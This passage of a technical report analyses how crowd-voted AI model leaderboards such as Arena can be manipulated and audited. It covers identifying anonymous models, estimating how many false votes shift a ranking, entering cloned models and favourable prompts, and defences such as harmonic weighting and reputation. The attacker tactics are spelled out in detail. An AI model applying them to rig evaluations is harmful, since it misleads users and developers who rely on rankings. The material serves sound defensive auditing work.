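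Heavier editing makes models harder to identify. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tried to tell eight model families apart, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Accuracy fell from 81% on the original answers to 67% after they trimmed the beginnings and endings and removed formatting, punctuation and capital letters. It was still 56% after another model also paraphrased the whole text. A site that showed voters text edited this heavily could not claim to be ranking the original answers.

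Slightly altering images has the same drawback. Naseh and colleagues reduced recognition from 90% to 75% with the smallest change they tried and to 46% with the largest. But larger changes are easier to see, and voters are judging how the picture looks. In their tests, trying to undo the smallest change did not help the attacker.

**Limiting repeated prompts** works well against classifiers based on word counts, because it stops the attacker from studying one question in advance, or at least makes them pay for new answers each time. It works less well against stronger classifiers. InterPol scored 91% or more on new Arena prompts with mixed rivals. Sun and colleagues told ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek apart 97.1% of the time, also without choosing revealing prompts. The limit is worth having, but an operator should rerun the test on new prompts with a trained language model before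 relying on it.

### Why developers recognise their own models

All of these tests measure what an outsider can do. A developer can identify its own models' answers more reliably by searching its logs for each Arena answer. An exact match almost certainly proves that the answer came from its model, even if that model is an unreleased variant that no outsider has seen.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* points out that a developer has other advantages. It knows the training data, so it can look for prompts that its model answers in an unusually predictable way. It can also add a secret watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that only someone with the key can detect. And it can calculate its model's word probabilities, which outsiders can't get from OpenAI's models, so it can use the stronger of Fleisig and colleagues' two methods even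 if its model is closed.

A developer could therefore recognise its own model at least as accurately as an operator's classifier does. Rewriting every answer would prevent exact matches in the logs, but a search for similar text would probably still find most of the answers. It is safest to assume that developers can recognise their own models in every battle, and to focus on limiting how many votes any one party can cast.

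## Calculating how many false votes would change a ranking

How far false votes can move a model in the ranking depends mainly on its gap to the next model and how many votes it already has. An operator can estimate this from those two numbers with simple arithmetic, then test the estimate by simulating attacks on a copy of its past votes.

### An estimate by hand

If its rivals' scores are held fixed, an AI model's Bradley–Terry score is the one at which its expected number of wins equals its actual number. If the model has n votes, all from battles it had about a 50% chance of winning, one false win adds a whole win to its actual total but only about half a win to its expected total. Its score then has to rise until the two totals are equal again.

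Near 50%, each extra point raises the chance of winning a battle by ln(10)/1,600, or about 0.00144. Over n battles, one point is therefore worth 0.00144n expected wins, and

points gained per false win = 0.5 / (0.00144 × n) ≈ 347 / n

For a model with 20,000 votes, each false win adds about 0.017 points, so closing a 10-point gap takes about 580 false wins. The formula also implies, as a rule of thumb, that false wins equal to 1% of a model's votes raise its score by about 3.5 points, however many votes it has.

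Leading models win more than half of their battles, so false votes can lower their scores more easily than raise them. If a model with n votes wins 70% of the time against opponents that all have the same score, it would probably have won an extra battle anyway, so a false win adds only 248/n points. A false loss is less expected and subtracts 579/n points. With 20,000 votes, this model needs about 800 false wins to rise by 10 points but only about 350 false losses to fall by 10.

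Error margins don't offer much protection either. For even battles, the standard error of a score is about 347/√n points, or 2.5 points with 20,000 votes. Only √n false wins, or about 141 in this case, would shift the score by that much. The margins measure random variation among honest votes, which partly cancels out, while false votes all move the score in the same direction.

### Votes and interactions in simulated attacks

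The simulations in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* provide a comparison for these estimates. The simulated attacker recognised the target model 95% of the time, voted for it (or against it, to lower its rank) and did not vote in any other battle. The researchers refitted the scores after every 1,000 interactions.

In the simulations, an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, in second place with 20,071 votes, needed 696 false votes to reach first, which the formula converts to a gain of 12 points. Pushing the leader, ChatGPT-4o-latest, down to second took 557 votes, or 13 points by the formula, so the two simulations imply about the same gap. The formula does worse for GPT-4o, which was third with 77,509 votes and needed 1,668 false votes to reach first. It converts those to only 7.5 points, less than the 12 points for the second-place model,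 even though third place can't be closer to first than second place is. The formula is accurate enough to distinguish hundreds of votes from tens of thousands, but not 700 from 1,200.

The 696 votes required about 45,000 interactions. The ranking had 129 models and each battle involves two, so under random pairing a given model appears in about one battle in 65.

The figure of 696 also seems to leave out votes the attacker would cast by mistake, because it matches the number of battles in which the target would appear. If the attacker's classifier wrongly flagged 5% of the other battles, the attacker would cast about 2,200 more votes. These would have little effect on the ranking, but the operator would have about 2,900 suspicious votes to find instead of 696.

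| Model and change in rank | Votes it already had | False votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest, 1st to 2nd | 14,514 | 557 | 35,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental), 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o, 3rd to 1st | 77,509 | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 4th | 47,703 | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA-13B, 129th to 128th | 2,443 | 126 | 10,000 |
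| LLaMA-13B, 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |
| LLaMA-13B, 129th to 79th | 2,443 | 1,304 | 85,000 |

Moving a low-ranked model a few places took only about 30% as many false votes as moving a high-ranked one, mostly because low-ranked models had fewer votes to begin with. Even near the top, the number of false votes needed to move a model one place can vary widely. GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to fifth after 163 false votes, while GPT-4o took 3,125 to fall from third to fourth.

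The attacker could also vote in the battles that didn't include the target, which would hide the unusual pattern of submitting 65 prompts for every vote. Choosing a winner at random or always voting for a tie hardly changed the total for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which stayed between 192,000 and 206,000 interactions.

The one-in-65 figure assumes that the site shows all models equally often, but sites tend to show new models more. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* reports an October 2024 test in which researchers sent 100 automated prompts to the live site and voted for a tie each time. Two versions of Yi-Lightning, released two days later, together wrote 20% of the answers, so each appeared in about one battle in five. At that rate, an attacker could collect 696 votes in about 3,500 interactions instead of 45,000. This is a small sample from one day, but it suggests that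 the best time to cheat for a model is just before its release.

The paper also gave one of the first estimates of how much damage false votes could do. It used a public set of 55,000 Arena votes and three models ranked 21st, 36th and 39th. When an attacker controlled 10% of the votes, each model rose at least four places. Careless voting could also distort the ranking. When 10% of the votes were random, one of the models rose five places and another fell five. But an attacker would need far less than 10% of the votes to make a small change near the top, and with 1%, one of the models being promoted fell two places. Later studies are more useful because they look for the smallest number of votes needed to change a ranking.

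### Votes on models other than the target

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears leaves 64 of every 65 battles unused. Min and colleagues showed how to use those battles too. The simplest way is to vote against the model ranked just above the target whenever that model appears. This lowers its score until the target overtakes it, even if the target's own score doesn't rise.

False votes can also raise the target's score indirectly, because a model's score depends on how strong its past opponents were. If false votes raise the score of a model that the target has often played, the target's score rises too. The target's gain is roughly the opponent's gain multiplied by the share of the target's battles that were against that opponent. If the opponent accounts for 2% of the battles and rises by 10 points, the target gains about 0.2 points. With more than a hundred models,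 this effect is small, so most of the benefit probably comes from lowering the scores of close rivals.

The simulation used about 1.7 million historical votes on 129 models. The researchers treated 90% of them as the existing record and used the rest to represent other people's votes during the attack. In each new battle, the attacker could vote for either model, vote for a tie or abstain. In one version of the attack, the attacker refitted the scores for each option and chose the option that most improved the target's position relative to the model just above it. In another, the attacker could see only the public scores and estimated each option's effect with an Elo-style update.

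With perfect identification, both versions raised six target models by about 10 places on average over 20,000 battles. Voting only when the target appeared raised them by 4 places.

Min and colleagues count every battle as a vote, even when the attacker doesn't vote, so their 20,000 "votes" are 20,000 interactions. The target would appear in only about 310 of these. The attacker who waited for it gained four places with about 310 votes, while the attacker who used every battle gained ten with up to 20,000. Using every battle takes fewer interactions for each place gained but can take 25 times as many votes. A site can therefore make this method harder by restricting votes, but to hinder an attacker who waits for the target, it would restrict prompts that aren't followed by a vote.

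The researchers then made the attack more difficult in several ways, using a target that began in 92nd place:

- **Imperfect identification.** When the attacker couldn't identify the models in 10% of the battles, both versions still gained eight places. When half of the battles were unidentifiable, the version with access to past votes gained four places and the version with only public scores gained six. Voting only for the target gained two.
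- **A target that rarely appears.** Even if the site never showed the target, the attacker could still raise it by five or six places. Voting only for the target naturally achieved nothing.
- **Other voters.** Adding 100,000 votes from other people cost the attack about one place.

The attacker with less information coped better with poor identification. Min and colleagues explain that this attacker keeps using the original public scores, so earlier mistakes don't distort its later choices.

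A smaller, more realistic test used 25 models, about 23,000 English-language votes and a trained classifier that was right about 79% of the time. The attack raised four target models by an average of five places when it used past votes and three when it used public scores. Voting only for the target gained less than two places, even when every identification was correct.

Most of these targets were far from the top, where many models have similar scores and a small gain can move a model up several places. Fleisig and colleagues found that the best predictor of how easily a model could be moved was the number of rivals up to 50 points above it. Their regression explained about two-thirds of the variation between models. A ten-place gain from 92nd is therefore a poor guide to how many false votes it would take to move a model from second to first.

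Fleisig and colleagues also found a much simpler voting rule, in which the attacker votes for the target whenever it appears and otherwise votes for the worse of the two models, without ever recalculating the scores. This rule brought 15 models into the top five, compared with 8 for a method that calculated the best choice in every battle, although that method produced the largest single rise. The simple rule probably works well near the top because it lowers the scores of all the other strong models, which a high-ranked target has to pass.

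### Why a large ranking can still have weak spots

Fleisig and colleagues tested how their attacks scale by varying their dataset from 25% to 200% of its original size, repeating existing battles to make the larger versions. The largest gain in rank stayed about the same when false votes made up the same share of the total. The number of false votes needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, as the 347/n formula predicts. On a ranking with 5 million votes, the 2% that was enough to gain two or three places would be 100,000 votes.

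The n in the formula is the number of votes for one model, not for the whole site. On the recent Arena leaderboard described earlier, the top model led by three points but had only 3,309 votes, compared with 15,792 for the runner-up. The formula implies that lifting the runner-up by three points would take about 136 false wins, while pushing the leader down by three would take about 29 false losses, or fewer if the leader usually wins. The millions of votes on other models do little to prevent this, because few of them give any information about the new leader.

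With about 300 models shown equally often, someone would need about 4,300 interactions to get 29 battles with the leader. If the leader appeared in one battle in five, as Yi-Lightning apparently did, about 145 would be enough. These numbers ignore Arena's filters and style correction, so they are estimates of how sensitive the scores are, not of how easily someone could cheat on the live site.

If the attack stops, the damage also shrinks as honest votes come in. Once they have doubled the model's total votes, the false votes shift its score half as much.

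### Searching for the votes that matter most

The simulations start with an attacker and count the votes needed. An audit can also start with the finished ranking and look for the smallest change to the votes that would alter it. Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so researchers estimate the influence of each vote separately. If an extra vote is added to the data, the gap between two models changes by roughly

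(y − p) × (g · H⁻¹x)

Here y is 1 if the first model in the battle won and 0 if it lost, and p is its chance of winning according to the current scores. The list x has +1 for that model, −1 for its opponent and 0 for all other models. The list g uses the same values to mark the two models whose gap is being measured. The matrix H measures how precisely the existing votes determine the scores. For one model with n evenly matched battles and rivals whose scores are held fixed, H is n/4, and the formula reduces to 347/n after conversion to Arena's points. Removing a vote reverses the sign.

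Because of the term (y − p), surprising results have the most influence. A loss in an even battle counts for 0.5, while a loss to an opponent that the model is expected to beat 95% of the time counts for 0.95.

The method in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* begins with the closest pair of models on either side of a boundary, such as the one between first and second place. It ranks the votes by their influence on the gap between the two models' scores, removes the most influential ones, and refits the scores to check whether the order changes. On about 50,000 votes, this takes under three minutes on a laptop.

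Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes (0.003%) was enough to change the leader. In both votes, GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to a much weaker model, once on a question about Python packages and once on one about C++ projects for a student's CV. Without those losses, it swapped places with GPT-4-1106-preview. The paper is inconsistent about which of them started in first place, but removing a model's losses can only help it. When the researchers showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, it judged that most users would prefer those from GPT-4-0125-preview. The two votes were probably careless or unusual, but nothing suggests that they were fraudulent.

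Deleting two votes was enough to change the leader because the top two models were almost tied. When the researchers removed every battle involving the second-placed model, it took 38 deletions to change the leader. When they also removed the models in third to fifth place, it took 63. Deleting votes at random had much less effect than deleting chosen ones. When the researchers deleted a random 1% of the votes, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. In each of the eight other datasets, the leader stayed first in every trial.

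Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the search to adding votes and flipping them (reversing the winner). The table shows how many changes it took to replace the leader in each search. The last column is for an attacker who can choose both the pairing and the winner of each added vote.

| Dataset | Votes | Removed, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* | Removed, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Flipped | Added |
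|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 | none found |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 | none found |
| MT-bench, human experts | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 | none found |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 | 55 |
| ATP tennis, top ten | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Flipping votes often takes about half as many changes as removing them, because each flip deletes a loss and adds a win. The two removal columns differ most for WebDev Arena, with 18 votes in one search and 179 in the other. Both teams confirmed their successful changes by refitting the rankings, so a small number is solid evidence that a ranking is fragile, but a large number may only mean that the search missed a smaller set of votes.

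The ranking from MT-bench, a set of 80 written questions with answers judged mostly by graduate students, was the hardest to change by removing votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* suggests that expert judges and carefully designed questions may be the reason. A wide gap between first and second place would also make a ranking hard to change, so the result doesn't show that experts alone make a ranking safer.

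In the addition tests, Vision Arena, WebDev Arena and MT-bench counted as robust because the search could not change the leader by adding up to 5% more votes. The tennis ranking was also robust when the stronger player had to win every added match. But these results probably make the rankings look safer than they are. Flipping 12 votes was enough to change the leader on WebDev Arena, so adding a few dozen well-chosen votes should be enough too, yet the search found no way to do it with up to 525. A likely reason is that the method raises the weight of each possible result from zero to one, which would let it add each result only once, while a real attacker can cast the same vote many times. MT-bench has six models and therefore only 30 possible results, so the search would be limited to 30 added votes there.

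Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that swapping two models took 13 times as many vote changes on average when they required that the models' confidence intervals not overlap afterward. For the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place on Arena, the number of added votes rose from 2 to 26. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* found a similar increase for first place on Arena, from 2 removed votes to 29, when models with overlapping intervals shared a rank. On Search Arena, though, the same rule lowered the number from 61 to 25, because any model joining or leaving the group tied for first counted as a change.

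### How far these audits apply to an outsider

An outsider can add votes but can't remove or flip other people's, so two of the three tests involve changes that only someone with database access could make. Those tests are still relevant to the operator, who regularly removes votes when filtering out suspected bots. If two votes decide which model ranks first, a slightly stricter filter could change the leader without any attack.

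An outsider can't choose the pairing either. The Arena dataset has 64 models, so there are 2,016 possible pairs. If the site picks pairs at random, each pair comes up about once in 2,000 battles, and the nine votes in the table could take thousands of interactions to cast. This is the main reason the simulated attacks need hundreds of votes while the audits find that fewer than ten can change a ranking.

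One test by Oyarhoseini and colleagues comes closer to what an outsider can do. The attacker saw random pairs one at a time and could vote or skip to try to move a model across a chosen boundary. Choosing votes by their influence took about 74 votes on average, and the method of Min and colleagues took 92. But each run ended after 120 battles, the datasets were small and the attacker knew which models were being compared, so the 19% saving is more informative than the totals. It suggests that better planning helps an attacker much less than finding a model with few votes and a close rival.

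### Auditing a ranking step by step

1. Write down the result that people rely on, such as which model has the highest score or which five models are at the top.
2. For the models on either side of that boundary, multiply the gap in points by each model's number of votes and divide by 347. This gives one estimate for lifting the lower model and another for pushing down the higher one. An attacker will choose the cheaper option.
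3. Use recent logs to find how often each model appears, and convert the votes into interactions. The average for the whole site is misleading for new models.
4. Run the removal search, refit the scores and read the votes it finds. Check whether they came from related accounts. For comparison, remove a random 1% of the votes 100 times and count how often the result changes.
5. Simulate attacks on a copy of the data, using the site's real pairing rates and the identification accuracy measured on its own answers. Test one attacker who votes only when the target appears and another who also votes against the models just above it. Count mistaken votes too, refit after every 1,000 interactions, and repeat the attack with different random pairings.
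6. Compare the results with the number of votes and interactions that one party could plausibly get past the site's defences. If the attack fits within that number, present the models as tied until more votes arrive. Repeat the audit whenever a new model enters near the top.

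## Choosing how votes are combined into a ranking

The number of false votes needed to change a ranking also depends on the rule that turns votes into scores. Most public rankings of AI models use the Bradley–Terry model, under which the order of two AI models can depend on which others are in the ranking. A cheat can therefore change the order without casting a false vote, by influencing which AI models compete or what people ask them.

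### How a third candidate can change the winner

Suppose 100 people choose between A and B, and B wins 51 to 49. Then C joins. Without changing their minds about A and B, the 49 people who prefer A rank the candidates A, C, B, and the other 51 rank them B, A, C.

The Borda count is a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it:

- A: 49 × 2 + 51 × 1 = 149 points
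- B: 51 × 2 + 49 × 0 = 102 points
- C: 49 × 1 + 51 × 0 = 49 points

A now wins easily. Everyone ranks A above C, so C's arrival gives A 100 extra points, while B gets only 51.

Model rankings have the same weakness. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to votes on randomly chosen pairs ranks the options in the same order as the Borda count, which they define as an option's average chance of beating the others. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) give a version for a limited number of votes, in which the two orders match if every pair gets the same number of votes. They match because the fitted scores make each model's expected wins equal its actual wins, so when all models face each other equally often, a model with more wins gets a higher score.

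In the example, with equal votes on each pair, the Bradley–Terry model would put A about 123 points above B. It would predict that A beats B 67% of the time, although A wins only 49% of their battles. B would rank above A only if the site collected more than about 25 times as many votes on A against B as on each of the other two pairs. Arena doesn't show all pairs equally often, so its ranking is not exactly a Borda count. Its choice of pairs can affect the order.

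The example depends on voters disagreeing in a pattern. If everyone had the same tastes and their votes differed only by chance, C would make no difference once there were enough votes. But real voters want different things, and a model can be excellent at coding but mediocre at poetry.

Fleisig and colleagues looked for the effect in their Arena data by removing one family of models at a time, such as all the Claude models, and comparing the order of the rest. Removing a family moved some other models by up to four places. Part of this came from having fewer votes, but the presence of the ChatGPT, Llama and Command R families raised some models further than removing the same number of random votes could explain. Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from a set of 64, along with 6% of the votes. This moved 28 of the others, one by 10 places. Sites often retire old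 models, so an operator should run the same check before doing so and treat any lead that depends on the presence of one other model as a tie.

### Entering copies of other developers' models

A cheat can lift target model A past B by entering copies of a model that usually beats B but loses to A. For each of 55 models, Fleisig and colleagues found the most helpful model to copy and added up to ten copies, assuming that each copy would get the same results as the original. The largest rise was 15 places, from 19th to 4th, but most were between one and seven.

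The average model in the data had about 3,600 battles, so ten copies of it would add about 36,000 to the original 100,000. Ordinary users would cast these votes, so the cheat wouldn't have to, but the operator would have to accept ten nearly identical entries. That seems unlikely on a site where the operator picks the entrants, but it seems much easier where anyone can submit a slightly retrained open-weight model.

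### Asking the questions that suit one model

Strategic prompting means voting honestly but choosing prompts that suit one model. To test it, Fleisig and colleagues found the language in which each model ranked highest and added up to 10,000 copies of existing battles in that language. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th with Hungarian prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. Some models changed rank after only 500 extra battles.

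These numbers are probably too high for a real attack, because the researchers allowed any language with at least 20 battles. A model can do well in 20 battles by luck, and copying those battles hundreds of times makes the luck look like skill. An attacker who typed new prompts in Croatian would have to win new battles. In the researchers' regression, models whose best language had fewer battles tended to rise further, which fits this explanation. But luck can't explain all of the rise, because the largest was still 14 places when the researchers grouped prompts by much broader labels, such as creativity and maths.

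The 45-place rise mentioned earlier came from adding copied models first and then favourable prompts. Only nine of the 55 models rose by more than ten places this way, so a 45-place rise is an extreme case.

### Entering copies of your own model

A developer can also enter several copies of its model and advertise whichever ranks highest by chance. Hays and colleagues call this the "lottery ticket" effect. It works like picking the best score from private tests, except that every copy appears in the public ranking. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%.

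A copy is also a new competitor, which can move the other scores up or down, but Hays and colleagues proved that this effect becomes small when there are many models and votes. In that case, entering another copy of a model that has a realistic chance of coming first benefits its developer.

They simulated this by treating Arena's published scores from January 1, 2026 as the models' true strengths and generating votes from them, so copies could help only through luck. One extra copy lifted some models by seven places or more. The gains were largest in the coding, expert and multi-turn rankings, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair. They were much smaller in the main text ranking, and close to zero for the very best and very worst models. Scores near the top were close together. When the paper appeared, the leader had only a 58% chance of beating the model in 20th place, a gap of about 56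 points, or three points per place.

The proposed remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each developer to rank its own models. If a model scores higher than one its developer ranked above it, the site lowers the higher score to match. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and ranks copy 1 first. If copy 1 scores 1500 and copy 2 scores 1510, both get 1500. If the scores are reversed, nothing changes. Either way, the developer's best score is the one copy 1 earned, so entering copy 2 does not raise it.

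In the simulations, this reduced the average gain from copies to about zero, although a few models still rose by up to two places. It also made the whole ranking more accurate, because the developers' knowledge corrected some of the random errors. The improvement disappeared only when the developers' rankings had about as many pairs in the wrong order as there were models.

But developers don't always have a reason to rank honestly. Suppose a company's closed model is slightly better than its open-weight model, but only the open one can win the open-weight category. An unlucky score for the closed model would drag the open one down, so the company would do better to rank the open one first. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the rule separately within each category, which removes this incentive but can put two models in different orders on different pages. In another version of the rule,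 the site ignores the developer's order for any two models whose error margins no longer overlap, so a wrong order can't distort the ranking forever.

A developer could also enter copies of a model one at a time until one ranks above the others by luck. To prevent this, the site could refuse to rank a new entry above an older one without evidence that it is better. The site also has to know which entries belong to the same developer. A company that enters a copy through a second company gets another chance at a lucky ranking, which is a Sybil attack by an entrant instead of a voter.

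Fleisig and colleagues suggest stopping anyone from entering many similar models at once, a simpler defence that they did not test. It would make entering ten copies of a rival's model impractical, but a developer needs only one extra copy of its own model to benefit. A strict limit would also exclude honest variants, such as a cheaper version of a large model.

### Giving less weight to copies

A site could count copies less instead of banning them. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies the same problem in reward models, where the copies are nearly identical answers, and proves that adding them can substantially change the scores from the standard training method. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a review, explains that comparisons among near-copies add little information, but the standard method still treats the number of copies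 as meaningful. Procaccia and colleagues' method gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, and they proved that near-copies then have little effect. In a small test with answers to one prompt and AI judges, copies changed the standard method's scores significantly more than the new method's.

To use this to rank models, an operator would need to measure how similar two models are. The classifiers that attackers use to de-anonymize models could help, since two entries that no classifier can tell apart are probably copies. But models from different companies can also write alike, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.6 do, and halving the weight of both for that would be unfair.

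Voting rules that resist copied candidates don't protect against repeated prompts. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that ignoring repeated votes would go against the idea of voting, in which a view should count for more if more people hold it. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the evaluation as a game in which the models and prompts are moves, and adding a copy of any move leaves the ratings unchanged. This would deal with both copied models and repeated prompts, but it would also ignore how often people ask each kind of question, which matters if the ranking is supposed to show which model is most useful to most people.

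### Harmonic weighting

Fleisig and colleagues tested a smaller change, based on elections in two Pacific countries. Kiribati has used the Borda count in some elections, and researchers found that people there manipulated the results by nominating extra candidates. Nauru uses the harmonic version, in which a voter's first choice gets 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. The same tactics seem to be much less effective there.

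Under the harmonic rule, A would still beat B in the example with A, B and C, by 74.5 points to 67.3. But the rule makes B much easier to defend. Under the Borda count, B would need the support of more than 67% of voters to beat A once C has joined, or 92% if ten copies of C join. Under the harmonic rule, the thresholds would be 57% and 65%.

Arena's voters don't rank all the models, so Fleisig and colleagues had to adapt the rule. They rank the models by head-to-head results and then give each win a weight that depends on the winner's rank r:

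weight = (1 − β) + β / r

At β = 0 this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and at β = 1 it is fully harmonic. The table shows how far copying the most helpful model could lift each of the 55 models. The last column, converted from the reported rank correlation, shows how much the rule changes the ranking before any attack.

| β | Average rise | Largest rise | Pairs of models that change order (of 1,485) |
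|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.74 places | 15 places | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.74 | 14 | about 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.63 | 10 | about 19 |
| 0.75 | 2.81 | 8 | about 40 |
| 1 | 4.39 | 12 | about 110 |

They prefer β = 0.75, which cuts the largest rise from 15 places to 8 but slightly increases the average rise. β = 0.5 seems a better compromise, because it lowers both the largest and the average rise and changes the order of only half as many pairs. With full harmonic weighting, the average model is easier to move than with no weighting.

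The weights also favour models that are already ahead. At β = 0.75, a win by the first-placed model counts about three times as much as a win by the tenth. If the two models won equally often against each other, the leader would appear to win 75% of the time after weighting. A false vote for the leader would also count about three times as much as one for the tenth-placed model. Fleisig and colleagues tested the rule only against copied models, so their results are not evidence that it also protects against false votes.

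### Balancing the kinds of prompt

Fleisig and colleagues propose limiting the effect of concentrated prompts by sorting prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight. A thousand extra Hungarian prompts would then make the Hungarian results more precise without giving Hungarian more weight in the overall ranking. They did not test this on data.

Equal weights would create a new problem, because an attacker could sway the ranking with a few votes in a small group. With 40 languages weighted equally, a language with 20 battles would decide 2.5% of the ranking. In a set of 100,000 votes, each of those battles would count 125 times as much as it does now. It would be safer to merge small groups and fix the weights in advance, for example at each language's share of last year's prompts. Language groups alone would not be enough, because an attacker could still concentrate on one subject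 within a language.

Fleisig and colleagues also describe, only in theory, a version without fixed groups, in which similar prompts and answers share their scores, so the hundredth battle of one kind has less effect than the first. This would make it harder for a cheater to exploit the boundaries between groups, but it requires measuring how similar each prompt and answer is to all the others, which may take a lot of computation.

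### Discarding unlikely votes

Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards a vote if past scores gave the losing model more than a set chance of winning. With the cut-off at 90%, their two attacks that used every battle still raised the target model by 10 and 9 places. With the cut-off at 70%, the strictest they tried, the attacks raised it by 6 and 7.

A model needs a lead of about 147 points to have a 70% chance of winning, so even the strictest filter misses false votes between closely ranked models. When the top 20 models are within 56 points of each other, the filter would do almost nothing to protect first place. It would still help against votes in which a top model lost to a much weaker one, like the two that decided first place in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*.

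The filter also discards honest votes. If one model really beats another 75% of the time, deleting the other 25% of votes makes the stronger model look unbeatable and widens the gap between their scores. A new model that had an unlucky start would lose credit for its most impressive wins. An operator would do better to investigate the accounts that cast surprising votes, and to delete the votes only if something else about those accounts is suspicious.

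### Filters that trust the majority

Another common defence is to discard reports that differ too much from the rest. *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this fails when people coordinate. In the paper's system, many people run the same benchmark and report the score. The system discards scores that are unusually far from the median and combines the others.

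They took 100 real scores for a model called InternLM3-8B on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, and replaced some of them with the same inflated number. With 10 false scores, the combined score rose from 71.90 to 72.70, enough to overtake a rival model at 72.46. With 50, the filter kept all 50 false scores and only 10 honest ones, which raised the share of false scores from 50% to 83%. Because half of the scores were identical, the median was close to the false number, and most of the honest scores, which varied a little, looked like outliers.

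The system also pays people more for scores closer to the median. This normally rewards careful work, but a group large enough to move the median would be paid for lying. Making everyone commit to a score before seeing the others' prevents copying, but it doesn't stop a group that agreed on a score beforehand.

Yang and colleagues tested benchmark scores, not votes. Honest scores cluster around one number, whereas a single vote for A or B can't be an outlier. A voting site can only check whether an account's votes differ from other people's, and this fails in the same way if coordinated accounts cast half of the votes that define what is normal. That can be far fewer than half of the votes on the site. If a new model has 3,309 votes spread evenly over 300 opponents, it has only about 11 against each, so another 11 coordinated votes would make up half of the votes on one pair.

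Error margins can mislead for the same reason. In Yang and colleagues' test, the margin narrowed as the score moved further from the honest result, because the false reports all agreed. Margins still help against small attacks, because swapping two models so that their margins don't overlap afterwards takes many more votes than only swapping their ranks. But in all seven of Oyarhoseini and colleagues' datasets, reversing 33 votes or fewer was enough to do this at the chosen boundary. An outsider can only add votes, and this worked only in the two Arena text datasets, where it took 32 or fewer.

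Hays and colleagues suggest that sites could also put models into groups instead of ranking them one by one. This would remove the reward for passing a model that is three points ahead, unless that model is in the next group up. Grouping only works if the site stops publishing exact scores, because otherwise bettors could keep using them to settle ties.

### Counting trusted accounts more

All of these rules count a vote from a fake account as much as a vote from a real one. Sybil-resilient rules try to limit the influence of fake accounts. SumUp, which Tran and colleagues described in 2009, collects votes through a network of users who trust each other. A thousand fake accounts with five links to real users can then deliver only about five votes. Arena's voters don't form a network like this, so the site would have to build one before using SumUp.

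Weighting votes by reputation is easier to add. The site gives each new account a small weight and increases it as the account builds a good record. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) tested this on a related problem, in which auditors vote on whether add-ons for AI systems are safe. Malicious auditors voted to approve a harmful add-on, and honest ones voted to reject it. The table shows how often a harmful add-on passed.

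| Starting reputation, as a share of the maximum | 30% malicious auditors | 40% malicious auditors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18% | 0.84% |
| 30% | 1.58% | 4.95% |
| 40% | 2.79% | 7.89% |

A low starting weight helps a lot because it gives a crowd of new accounts little influence, but it doesn't stop patient attackers. *MiniRep* (2026), which is about AI agents that debate a question and then combine their answers, points out that an agent can answer honestly until it has a high reputation and then use that reputation to push through one false answer. The paper's solution is to check each new answer as well as the agent's past record, and to limit the combined weight of agents that look like copies of each other. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) combines trust scores with methods that limit the effect of extreme ratings, and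 warns that attackers can exploit the trust scores.

Reputation works better for auditing add-ons than for a ranking like Arena's, because an add-on is either harmful or not, and auditors can eventually earn trust by being right. There is usually no right answer when someone prefers one cover letter to another, so the site can only reward people for agreeing with the majority. That would punish honest people with unusual tastes, and a cheat could earn trust by voting for whichever model ranks higher.

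Most of Arena's early users, with about three conversations each, would also never have voted often enough to earn a reputation. The ranking would have depended mainly on a few heavy users, and a cheater using a script can easily look like one. Reputation should work better in a small pool of paid raters, who judge thousands of answers each and can be tested on questions with known answers.

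## Making each account costly to obtain and use

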